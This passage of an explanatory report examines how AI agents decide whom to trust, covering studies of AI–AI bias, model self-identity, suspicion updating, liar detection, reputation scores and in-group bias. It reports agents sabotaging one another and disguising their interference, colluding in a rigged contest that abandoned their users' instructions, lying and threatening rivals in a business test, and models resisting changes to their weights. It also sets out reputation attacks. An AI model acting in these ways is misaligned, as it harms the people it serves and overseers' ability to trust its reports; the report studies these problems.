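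A preference for machine-written text in general is much better established. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between a person's description and a model's description of the same consumer product, scientific paper or film. For products, every model chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI assistants making purchases or selecting papers could come to favour other AI systems, and people who write with their help, over everyone else.

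In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) doubts that the models were recognising AI authorship, because nothing told them who had written each text. Their choices may instead reflect the style of the text. A separate study by Wataoka and colleagues supports this reading. It found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

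If models favoured their own kind in the narrow sense of the same model, each should prefer its own model's writing to that of the others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalysing 21,828 of Laurito and colleagues' trials. Each of the five models had judged text from all five, so the analysis could separate any extra preference for a model's own text from the text's general appeal and the judge's general liking for machine prose. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points, so any such preference in this setting is small.

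Żatuchin also examined one comparable data set, by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. The extra preference for a model's own passages was nearly 15 points, and it was almost as large for passages by models from the same family. A model's own passage repeats the answer the model would give without it, so this may be a preference for passages that agree with that answer.

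The unknown bot's familiar writing style is therefore poor evidence that it is the same kind of agent as Alder's scheduler. Any of several models could have written the message, and a thief could have used one to do so. The scheduler may still be more inclined to accept the message than a clumsy note from an honest lorry driver.

### Being told "you are playing yourself"

Recognition would matter less if someone told an agent that its counterpart was a copy. Long and Teplica tested this situation with a game in which players receive 10 points in each of 20 rounds and choose how many to put in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. With two players, a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a selfish player keeps everything, although both do better if both contribute than if neither does.

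In some games the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent", and in others it gave the model's own name as the opponent's. That name was false in the first two of the three studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Each model also received an instruction to favour the common good, an instruction to favour its own score, or only the rules.

The opponent's name changed contributions by up to about 4 points, raising some and lowering others. In the first study, every model except Llama 4 tended to give less to its supposed self when told to favour the common good, and more when told to be selfish. Long and Teplica suggest that the models expected an opponent with the same abilities, which may have made the cooperative ones more cautious. The name could also have worked simply as a group label, which might cause in-group bias. When Long and Teplica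 reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, no average difference exceeded 1.3 points, and several changed sign.

Only the third study used real copies of a model, playing in groups of four. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing with copies and instructed to favour the common good. Llama 4, when instructed to be selfish, stopped contributing earlier if it knew the others were copies. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Five of the twelve comparisons were not significant, and the study tested 2025 models in a toy game, so the safest conclusion is that telling a model it is playing with copies can change how much it contributes, but nobody can yet predict in which direction.

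### Where a model draws the line around itself

"Yourself" is also ambiguous for a language model. *The Artificial Self* describes six boundaries that a model could reasonably draw around itself. Applied to Alder's scheduler, they give different answers about who its own kind is:

| The scheduler takes itself to be | Its own kind in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| This one running instance | No other agent |
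| The weights, the numbers that training fixed | Birch's scheduler |
| A persona, a pattern of character | Any agent with that character, perhaps on another model |
| The model family across its versions | Birch's scheduler and agents on older or newer versions |
| The model with its tools, memory and prompts | No other agent |
| All running instances taken together | Birch's scheduler, as part of the same self |

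What an agent identifies with affects what it would protect. *The Artificial Self* argues that a system that identified with its weights might resist changes to them, while one that identified with a persona might try to get its transcripts into its successor's training data. A system that identified with all its instances might sacrifice some of them for the rest.

Models do not hold firmly to one of these boundaries. Many follow cues from the user and the surrounding text, and assistants from other companies have wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different boundary can change its actions as much as giving it a different goal. Assumptions about identity can also carry over from a conversation on an unrelated subject. An agent's idea of its own kind may therefore change during a task, and a counterpart can influence that change. For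 example, if the unknown bot opens with "we instances should help each other", it is proposing a boundary that includes itself.

Developers can reduce this by stating in the agent's instructions who it works for and which agents it may trust. But everything else the agent reads also influences what it does, so the scheduler's software should still check a credential when something valuable is at stake.

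### How alike copies act

Copies of the same model often do the same thing, whatever they take themselves to be. When Anthropic had 30 agents on the same model start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two of the 30 agents picked at random would have used the same name at least 35% of the time, although they could have chosen almost any name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents for something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. The agents in the swarm could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

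This makes the assumption behind superrationality more plausible for copies than for people. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude, but still much less than humans in the same situation. Schedulers with different owners and orders would presumably match less often than Anthropic's agents, and no experiment here tests whether they would make the same choice about whether to cooperate.

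Acting alike also doesn't help when agents need to act differently, as when both schedulers want the earliest dock. Anthropic saw this on a larger scale when it gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. Each began checking the queue up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

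## Working out from behaviour who is on one's side

An agent that can't rely on credentials, a member list or likeness can still watch what the others do. Suppose Alder's scheduler starts booking docks in a second warehouse, where it has never met the other agents. It has to work with them from the first morning while finding out what each one can do and whose side that agent is on.

Researchers call the cooperative part of this problem ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged their field to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met. In their example, a cyclist falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. Several passers-by rush to help, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. To compare two candidate agents, Stone and colleagues propose taking a team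 that can already do a task and replacing a random member with each candidate in turn. The better candidate is the one whose teams score higher over many tasks and sets of teammates.

One suggested design gives an agent a way of behaving for each class of teammate and a method for recognising the class. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) calls these classes types. A type is a hypothesis about how an agent chooses its actions. Designers can write the types by hand, learn them from records or generate them in simulation, and one project took them from a large number of students' assignment submissions. The agent gives each type a starting probability, often the same for all, and revises the probabilities after each action it observes. For example, a scheduler might not know whether a forklift fetches the nearest pallet or the oldest order first. If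 the forklift drives past a near pallet to reach an older order, the second type becomes more likely, and the scheduler can plan accordingly.

Most of this research assumes that all the agents want the same thing. Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates to have their own goals, provided these don't conflict with the common task. Under these assumptions, an odd action is evidence about a teammate's abilities or plans, not its loyalty. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a well-informed player may do best by choosing an option with a lower payoff, because its less informed partner learns from the result. An observer who doubted the player's loyalty could mistake this choice for sabotage.

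Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, found little research that did not assume full cooperation. They point out that an adversary might secretly control a teammate, and an agent may need to treat such a teammate differently from one that is merely unskilled.

### Updating a suspicion

The simplest way to allow for adversaries is to add a hostile type. Suppose one peer in five in the new warehouse is hostile, and the scheduler compares each peer's reports about the docks with the others' reports. The others contradict a hostile peer's report with probability 0.6. Honest agents also make mistakes, so the others contradict an honest peer's report with probability 0.1.

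The scheduler's suspicion of a peer is the probability it gives to the peer being hostile, which starts at 0.2. Out of 100 such peers, 20 are hostile, and 12 of those will have their first report contradicted. So will 8 of the 80 honest ones. A peer with one contradicted report is therefore hostile in 12 cases out of 20:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

For a second contradicted report, the scheduler repeats the calculation, starting from 0.6:

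(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9

Reports that nobody contradicts reduce suspicion, because they are more common from honest peers (0.9) than from hostile ones (0.4):

| Suspicion before | After a contradicted report | After an uncontradicted report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

The second step assumes that the two contradictions are independent. If both come from a gate controller whose clock is an hour slow, the second adds almost nothing. The result also depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the others contradicted honest peers 30% of the time instead of 10%, one contradiction would raise suspicion only to 0.33. Someone has to estimate these figures from earlier cases in which the hostile peers were identified, and a new warehouse has no such cases.

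### A hostile peer that behaves well at first

A hostile peer can defeat this method by reporting as honestly as the others. Suppose nobody contradicts its first five reports. The scheduler expects hostile peers to lie often, so its suspicion of this peer falls from 0.2 to about 0.004. The peer can then lie about the one delivery it wants to steal. After three contradicted reports in a row, suspicion would still be just under a half.

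The scheduler could add a type for peers that imitate honest ones until a lie is worth telling. Until then, an imitator is as likely as an honest peer to send any given report, so reports cannot distinguish the two. If half of the hostile peers are imitators, a long clean record can rule out the other half, but the probability that a peer is hostile never falls below 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The scheduler should therefore limit how much depends on any one report. An 11% risk may be acceptable for booking a dock but not for releasing a lorry full of electronics.

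Language models can make the same inference without explicit types, from a record of what each peer has done. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, had models write a profile of each peer from its answers to five earlier questions. The models then received the profiles, a new question and the peers' answers to it. In one version, one of four peers was always right and the other three gave plausible answers with small planted errors. On 40 difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% alone and 100% when it had the profiles and the peers' final answers.

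Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when the peer with the good record gives a wrong answer and one with a bad record gives the right one. Using the record, which had helped when peers were consistent, now did harm. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, working from profiles, fell by more than 40%. Two small models that received the history and the new question together, without writing profiles, lost at most 11 percentage points, because they largely ignored the history and judged the current answers.

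### Hidden-role games

Games such as Werewolf and Mafia show how much a group can gain by keeping its membership secret. In a seven-player game, for example, two players are werewolves who know each other's roles, and the other five are villagers who know only their own. Each day, all the players vote to remove one player, and each night the werewolves remove a villager. The villagers win if they remove both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers.

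If everyone knew who the werewolves were, the villagers would vote one out on the first day and the other on the second, and would always win. Now suppose nobody has any useful information, so that each vote removes a player at random. The first vote hits a werewolf with probability 2/7, which leaves the villagers a 7/15 chance of winning. If it hits a villager instead, their chance is 2/15. Altogether, they win with probability

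2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35 ≈ 0.23

In a game of Werewolf with five villagers and two werewolves, the werewolves have no chance of winning if everyone knows who they are. If their identities are secret and the villagers vote at random, the werewolves win 77% of the time. Villagers can do better than random voting by comparing players' statements and votes, but the werewolves can also vote together and accuse honest players.

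Villagers also find it harder to use what they know. In Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate game of this kind, some good players have powers that reveal information. A player who discloses such a power too early is likely to be killed that night, but one who keeps quiet can't help the others. The evil players can share information safely from the start because they know who is on their team.

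A developer had Claude models from 2024 and 2025 play this game, then read a few dozen of the games. The evil players seldom planned together, and when their instructions suggested specific tactics, they used only those. In one game, a player whom the rules had confirmed as good invented a false rule, and three good players accepted it without question. These are qualitative observations of older models, so they can't establish how often either behaviour occurs.

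### One liar among four scouts

In the August 2026 study in which copies of Claude sabotaged one another, Anthropic also measured how well current models detect a liar. In each episode, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about things it could not observe. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and its lies affected the decisions. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but an honest scout's report would eventually contradict one of the lies.

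Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies on route decisions based on reports from scouts, one of which was a liar. One policy averaged all the reports, and the other ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell as low as 0.62. Newer models closed more of the accuracy gap between trusting everyone and knowing who was lying.

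This is encouraging, but the liar was easy to catch because it lied at the same rate throughout, without first building up a good record, and other scouts could see some of the same facts. An imitator that waited to lie until it got a question only it could answer would probably have done better.

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) argues that language models are gullible in this way because they lack the scepticism that people normally use to vet information. It proposes a system that monitors messages between agents and keeps a trust record for each agent, updated as they work. This would help against Anthropic's scripted liar, but an imitator could still build up a good record.

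### When the lone voice is right

Distrust of a peer that disagrees with everyone else can also lead a group to the wrong answer. Suppose four agents must choose between dock 2 and dock 4 for a heavy delivery. All of them know the same three facts favouring dock 4. Each also knows one fact favouring dock 2 that the others don't. If the facts are equally important, dock 2 is better by four to three, but each agent knows three facts for dock 4 and only one for dock 2. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group finds the right answer only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

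Anthropic gave groups of four agents such problems, which involved choices about hiring, investments and property. The agents discussed the options and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. If all four agents had voted by tossing coins, at least three would have chosen the better option 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the problems were not too hard.

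In studies of people, group discussion tends to return to what everyone already knows. Members either never mention facts that only they know or stop pressing them once the group seems to agree. Anthropic's results match this pattern.

### Why suspicion and receptivity conflict

In the scout experiment, the listener should discount the one source that contradicts the rest, but in a hidden profile task that source may have the decisive fact. An agent that simply becomes more suspicious will do better at the first task and worse at the second.

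If the scheduler in the second warehouse ignores every peer whose first report the others contradict, it excludes 12 of the 20 hostile peers but also 8 of the 80 honest ones. If it waits for two contradicted reports in a row, it excludes about one honest peer but only about 7 hostile ones.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, observed the same conflict when they trained language models. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do each when appropriate:

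| Training | Adopted misinformation | Right after a correct objection to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 22.7% | 68.7% |

The last row shows that a model can improve on both measures at once if it gets better at telling good corrections from bad ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined a smaller model with the same balanced training and found that it mostly changed its answer when it gave the other agent's answer a higher probability than its own. This works for trivia because the model has some knowledge of the subject. It would help Alder's scheduler much less, because the scheduler's training contains nothing about which dock is free this afternoon.

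The scheduler has to consider what each peer could see. Suppose a lorry breaks down in front of dock 4 and only the gate controller's camera shows it. The other agents' records list the dock as free, so they contradict the controller's accurate warning. An honest peer in this position is contradicted about as often as a hostile one, so the contradiction should leave the scheduler's suspicion unchanged. If the scheduler still applies its usual figures of 0.6 and 0.1, however, its suspicion of the controller rises to 0.6 after the first warning and 0.9 after the second.

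Anthropic argues that people manage this conflict by making trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Such institutions correct misplaced trust without requiring each person to judge the truth better. Agents so far have no equivalent, and when they meet, they usually have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

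### Colleagues mistaken for saboteurs

An agent can also go wrong because the true explanation is missing from its list of types. This seems to have happened to the three copies of Claude that were told to rewrite one program in different languages and took one another for saboteurs. Anthropic based that experiment on something it had seen in real use. In episodes lasting four hours each, the sabotage grew more aggressive over time, and some agents disguised their own interference as another agent's work.

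An example with made-up figures shows how a missing type could lead to this. Suppose an agent believes that 2% of its peers are saboteurs, who would each overwrite its work with probability 0.9, and that the rest are harmless and would do so with probability 0.01. If a peer overwrites its work once, the agent's estimate that this peer is a saboteur rises to 65%. Now suppose the agent also believes that 10% of its peers are colleagues with contradictory orders, who would overwrite its work as often as saboteurs would. The same event then raises its estimate of sabotage to only 15%, and the most likely explanation, at 77%, is that the peer is a colleague with contradictory orders.

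Retaliation makes the mistake harder to correct. Once an agent has blocked a colleague in self-defence, the colleague has real evidence of sabotage, and its response seems to confirm the first agent's suspicion. However, competing sellers in the same study soon fixed prices together, so the agents were not suspicious of everyone.

Many episodes ended in a truce after an agent recognised that the others were following conflicting orders. That agent left a message in the shared files, apologised, removed its harmful code and asked for a person to decide. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Anthropic suspects that considering what the others are trying to do helps a model make peace, but found that the more capable Mythos models were not strictly better at doing so.

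A truce between agents can also leave their principals worse off. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

Developers can't solve this just by training agents to be more wary. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that agents need to resist exploitation without starting needless conflicts. He cites Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses. Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in this test after Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to the combination of that training and training on business tasks. The behaviour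 disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either, so it isn't clear how much the training to resist adversarial agents contributed.

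## The trust that membership brings: reputation, recommendation and in-group bias

Watching a peer takes time, and Alder's scheduler often has to deal with agents it has never watched. Members of a group can help by telling one another how earlier jobs went. Buhnova distinguishes direct trust, which is based on an agent's own dealings, from indirect trust, which is based on other agents' opinions. Indirect trust is one of the main advantages of belonging to a group, but a dishonest agent can fake opinions far more easily than a long record of good work.

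### Competence, intent and recommendations

The forklift controller has no motive to harm Alder, but it may drop a fragile load. The supplier's purchasing agent forecasts deliveries very well, but it may exaggerate a shortage to get a better price. Alder's scheduler can therefore trust an agent's intent without trusting its competence, or the reverse. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (Lin and Dong, 2017) includes both competence and intent, which it calls willingness, in its definition of trust.

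A competent and well-meaning agent can still give poor recommendations. The forklift may fetch every pallet correctly without knowing which hauliers are punctual. The gate controller can't drive a lorry, but it sees every lorry arrive, so it may judge hauliers better than any other agent in the building. An agent's intent can also vary with the subject. The purchasing agent might carry out Alder's orders faithfully but still overrate a haulier that its own firm partly owns.

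Many trust models ignore this and simply multiply trust along a chain. If Alder's scheduler trusts the purchasing agent at 0.9, and the purchasing agent trusts the haulier's bot at 0.8, the scheduler trusts the bot at 0.72. Lin and Dong object that the 0.9 may describe how well the purchasing agent does its own job, when the scheduler needs to know how well it judges others. In their version, *q* is the scheduler's trust in the purchasing agent as a recommender, and *t* is the purchasing agent's trust in the bot for the same kind of job:

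trust = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)

The last term covers cases in which the recommender doubts the bot and is wrong. With 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.74. If both numbers were 0.1, the formula would give 0.82, because it counts a bad judge's distrust of the bot as evidence that the bot is trustworthy. Bad judges are not wrong that reliably, so Lin and Dong apply the formula only when both numbers exceed a high threshold.

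They also let an agent reuse trust from earlier jobs. Suppose the haulier's bot has trust scores of 0.9 for its arrival times and 0.6 for its load weights, and a new job needs both equally. Their method takes the weighted average, 0.75. This is too high if the job fails whenever either the arrival time or the load weight is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are right is only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

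How much trust a job requires depends on what the scheduler could lose. Lin and Dong compare candidates by expected profit, where *S* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from success, *D* the damage from failure and *C* the cost of delegating:

*S* × *G* − (1 − *S*) × *D* − *C*

Suppose a scheduler deals with a peer that succeeds 95% of the time. If a dock swap gains £20 when it succeeds, does £100 of damage when it fails and costs £2 either way, the scheduler's expected profit is £19 − £5 − £2 = £12. If the same peer handles electronics worth £50,000, with the same gain and cost, the scheduler's expected loss is £2,483. The peer also has good reason to check the scheduler. In Lin and Dong's example, a person lending out a camera needs to know that the borrower won't misuse it.

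### The beta reputation score

A group can collect its members' reports and turn them into a reputation score, a number that summarises an agent's past conduct. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a simple one in 2002, the beta reputation score. If an agent has *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, then

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

This is the probability that the next job goes well, for an observer who initially considered every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. A newcomer scores 1/2, and one good report raises that to 2/3. An agent with 80 good reports and 20 bad ones scores 81/102, or about 0.79. The added 1 and 2 keep a single report from producing a score of 0 or 1, and they matter less as reports accumulate.

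The formula gives every report equal weight. A device with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones scores 3/12 = 0.25. If 100 accomplices each send one false good report, its score rises to 103/112, or about 0.92, which is higher than the score of the honest agent with 80 good reports. A single party could pose as all 100 accomplices under different names, which security researchers call Sybil identities.

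Discarding reports that disagree with the majority would make the score less accurate here, because 100 of the 110 reports are false. A better defence is to discount each report according to how far the group trusts the reporter's recommendations. If reports from unknown agents count for 0.05 each, the 100 false ones add only 5 to *r*, and the device scores 8/17, or about 0.47. That is still nearly double the correct score, and 1,000 false reports would raise it to 0.85. The group therefore also needs to limit the total weight of reports from unknown agents.

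This defence also lowers the scores of honest newcomers. Suppose a new haulier has done ten good jobs, all for agents that are also new. The ten reports would give it a score of 11/12, or about 0.92, at full weight, but only 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 at a weight of 0.05, which is little better than the score of an agent with no record.

### EigenTrust

The discount has to come from somewhere. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, calculates it from the reports themselves. A peer's ratings count for more if other well-rated peers rate it highly. The calculation goes like this:

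1. Each peer subtracts its bad dealings with every other peer from its good ones. It replaces negative results with zero.
2. It divides the results by their total, so that its ratings add up to 1. The rating that peer *i* gives peer *j* is *c*(*i*, *j*).
3. The peers start with equal shares of trust, which add up to 1. In each round, every peer passes its trust to the peers it rates, in proportion to its ratings.
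4. A fixed fraction *a* of all trust goes to a few pre-trusted peers in every round, whatever the ratings.

The rounds continue until the shares stop changing. For each peer *j*, one round is

*t*(*j*, new) = (1 − *a*) × Σ *c*(*i*, *j*) × *t*(*i*, old) + *a* × *p*(*j*)

The sum runs over all peers *i*. If there are *m* pre-trusted peers, *p*(*j*) is 1/*m* for each of them and zero for every other peer.

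Suppose the gate controller gives all its rating to Alder's scheduler. The scheduler gives 90% of its rating to the gate controller and 10% to the haulier's bot, which once did a job well. The bot belongs to a ring of confederates that rate only one another. The final shares are:

| | Gate controller | Alder's scheduler | Whole ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted peer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate controller pre-trusted, *a* = 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

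Without a pre-trusted peer, the ring ends up with all the trust, because trust that enters it never leaves. With one, the ring loses a fifth of its trust each round and receives only 8% of the scheduler's, so its total settles at 0.4 times the scheduler's share, or 0.15. That total is the same whether the ring has two members or 100, because extra members only divide it further. If the scheduler had not rated the bot, the ring would have had no trust. But an attacker can earn that one rating honestly and then use the whole ring.

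EigenTrust puts newcomers at a greater disadvantage than the beta score does. Nobody has rated them, so their trust score is zero, and peers that choose only trusted partners will never give them a first job. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina suggest choosing a peer with zero trust about 10% of the time. A scheduler that makes 50 bookings a day would then make about five with strangers, some of whom may be dishonest. The subtraction in step 1 also gives a known cheat the same zero as a newcomer.

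The beta score is more generous to newcomers, but a device with a score of 0.25 can double it by leaving and rejoining under a new name. Buhnova calls this whitewashing. A group that trusts newcomers will also trust returning cheats unless a credential links the new name to the old one. The pre-trusted peers are also a problem, because somebody must choose them. An attacker who takes over the gate controller can direct most of the group's trust to any device.

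### Devices with social relations

Connected devices often have too few dealings with one another to build up a record. Researchers on the Social Internet of Things propose that devices form relations much as people do and use them to find services. Sagar, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Trustworthiness Management in the Social Internet of Things*, describe devices that form these relations by themselves, under rules set by their owners. *Trust-SIoT* (2022) defines five common relations. In the warehouse, they would be evidence of different things:

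| Relation | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Alder's scheduler and Alder's forklift | Shared intent, since both serve Alder |
| Place | The forklift and the gate controller | Each can observe some of what the other does |
| Maker | Two forklifts from the same production batch | Similar competence, and the same faults |
| Work | The gate's camera and lock, which admit lorries together | A record of joint jobs |
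| Owners who meet | The phones of Alder's foreman and a regular driver | Some familiarity, but little about either phone |

Lin and Dong suggest using such relations to set a device's starting score, which would help newcomers. But a stranger's forklift can falsely claim that Alder owns it, so the scheduler should raise the starting score only after checking a credential.

Attackers can manipulate scores in several ways, and Buhnova defines the main ones. The examples use the beta score with every report at full weight:

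| Attack | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | A device recommends itself, then serves badly once chosen | 20 reports about itself lift a device with 2 good and 8 bad reports from 0.25 to 0.72 |
| Ballot-stuffing | A group praises a bad device | 100 false reports lift the same device to 0.92 |
| Bad-mouthing | A group complains about a good device | 100 false complaints cut a device with 8 good and 2 bad reports from 0.75 to 0.08 |
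| On-off behaviour | A device switches between good and bad service | A device that cheats on every tenth job scores 0.89 after 100 jobs |

A group can stop simple self-promotion by rejecting devices' reports about themselves. EigenTrust limits ballot-stuffing. It also reduces the effect of bad-mouthing, because a false complaint can't take away the trust that other peers give.

On-off behaviour is harder to stop because the good reports are true. One response is to give recent conduct more weight. Lin and Dong update their estimates like this, with a forgetting factor β between 0 and 1:

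new estimate = β × old estimate + (1 − β) × latest result

With β = 0.9, a device with a perfect estimate of 1 falls only to 0.9 after a failure. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.5, but three good jobs bring it back to 0.94. A group that reacts quickly to bad conduct therefore also restores trust quickly, and an on-off device can work out how many good jobs it needs to rebuild its estimate before cheating again. Weighting results by the damage they cause helps more than adjusting β. A stolen load of electronics should count for far more than nine punctual deliveries, as it does in Lin and Dong's profit formula.

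Lin and Dong also give extra credit for success in difficult conditions. They divide the result by a score between 0 and 1 for how favourable the conditions were, so a success at 0.5 counts double. This is fair to a haulier that delivers through a snowstorm, but a device that can exaggerate the bad weather can promote itself by doing so.

### What language-model agents add to these schemes

*Trust-as-a-Service* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that a language-model agent on a central server choose the measures used to assess devices for each job, instead of applying one fixed formula to every job. In the paper's example, a device needs help with a facial recognition task that involves one gigabyte of data. It sends a request in ordinary language for helpers that respond quickly and have been fast and accurate over the past week. The agent turns this request into measures such as speed and accuracy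 over seven days, storage space and processor capacity. It then queries the devices that do this kind of work and returns its assessments to the requesting device, which assigns the task.

This keeps different grounds for trust separate, whereas a single score would mix them. Zhu and Wang argue for a central server partly because devices may not want to reveal their records to competitors but might share them with a neutral party. The group must then trust that party, and Buhnova warns that a failure at the centre of such a scheme can destroy trust throughout the group. The server also gets its report on each job by calling a function on the device that did the job. Unless the server checks that report against another source, a device can promote itself by exaggerating how well it did.

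Zhu and Wang report that their system selected the right helpers in 100% of cases in their own experiments. Researchers have tested trust schemes for devices mostly in simulation, so it is hard to know how the schemes would perform against real attackers, who can study a scheme and look for attacks that the simulation's designer missed. Lin and Dong, for example, ran simulations on connection data from Facebook, Google+ and Twitter, then checked their model on an experimental network of devices.

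### Favouring agents with the same label

A reputation system also depends on members judging outsiders fairly. In-group bias means treating an agent better because it carries the same group label, regardless of its conduct. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, tested for this bias with meaningless labels. Each simulation had 20 agents on the same model, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the simulation paired one agent with a random partner, and the agent chose to compliment, cooperate with, criticise or gossip to its partner, offer it an alliance, or stay neutral. The choice changed the agents' trust in each other, scored from 0 to 1. Lee tested six model families and ran each condition 20 times per family.

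Agents trusted both groups about equally when the prompt hid their partner's label, but agents in every model family trusted their own group more when the prompt showed it. The average gap in trust ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3 and was still growing after 500 turns. Agents rarely treated outsiders badly, but they complimented their own group and gave outsiders neutral replies. In one pair of consecutive turns, an agent that trusted two partners equally, at 0.50, complimented the one that shared its label and only greeted the other.

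The gap in trust comes partly from the simulation's rules. A compliment raises trust on both sides, and each agent sees its trust scores before it acts, so a small preference can reinforce itself. In a version without language models, Lee found that each percentage point of preference for the agent's own group added about 0.012 to the gap after 500 turns. The agents' choices are better evidence about the models than the trust gap is. Across the main actions, the difference between the groups ranged from about 6 to 30 percentage points, although Lee's abstract gives 5 to 16. Lee also reports very large standardised effects, up to 4.52, but these measure how consistently the bias appeared across repeated runs rather than how large it was.

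Lee also tested possible explanations for the bias. When only the labels of the two agents in each meeting were shown, without those of the other 18, between 34% and 80% of the effect remained. Limiting how often agents could cooperate did not significantly increase the bias in any model family. Telling agents that their groups were competing reduced the standardised effect in four of the six families, partly because agents in three of those families then complimented almost everyone. Only Qwen3 and Falcon formed networks in which agents mostly trusted their own group.

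An operator who only counted each agent's actions would miss this bias, because criticism and gossip did not increase when labels were visible. To detect it, the operator would have to compare how agents treated each group. It is unclear how far the result applies elsewhere, because Lee tested small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the agents had no task that favouritism could make them fail.

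### Believing one's own group when it is wrong

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) told a model to play a person, such as a software engineer, and answer a multiple-choice question. The model then saw answers from two peers, one with a similar description, such as a data scientist, and one with a different description, such as an artist. When both peers were wrong, the models usually adopted the similar peer's answer more often. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, this preference grew from 4.3 to 20.8 percentage points as the two peers' descriptions became more different.

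Lei and colleagues also gave the models a single wrong answer, and in another test one of the two peers was right and the other wrong. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro. The last two columns are for the peers whose descriptions differed most.

| Model | Extra errors after a similar peer's wrong answer | Extra errors after a different peer's wrong answer | Accuracy when only the similar peer is right | Accuracy when only the different peer is right |
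|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1 points | 14.2 points | 87.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7 points | 17.5 points | 86.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0 points | 41.4 points | 86.1% | 49.8% |

When one peer spoke alone, similarity raised the error rate by only about 3 to 6 points, and most of the harm came from believing a wrong peer at all. Similarity mattered much more when the model had to choose between two peers, changing its accuracy by 26 to 36 points. The preference for similar peers was also stronger in subjects the model knew less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between its unaided accuracy and its bias. This is worrying because those are the subjects where an agent most needs outside help.

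The preference is sometimes reasonable, since a data scientist probably knows more than an artist about some exam questions. The instruction to play a person may also have led the models to imitate human favouritism. But when Lei and colleagues removed the peers' descriptions and kept their answers, the preference nearly disappeared.

Lei and colleagues tested three remedies, all of which reduced the bias. The most effective was also the simplest, an instruction to judge each answer on its merits and ignore any shared background. The next best made the model argue first that each peer was wrong and then that each was right. The least effective made it imagine the views of a logician and a sceptic. The tests used only GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, however, and a hostile peer could try to persuade an agent to disregard an instruction to ignore shared background.

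### Favouring agents that agree

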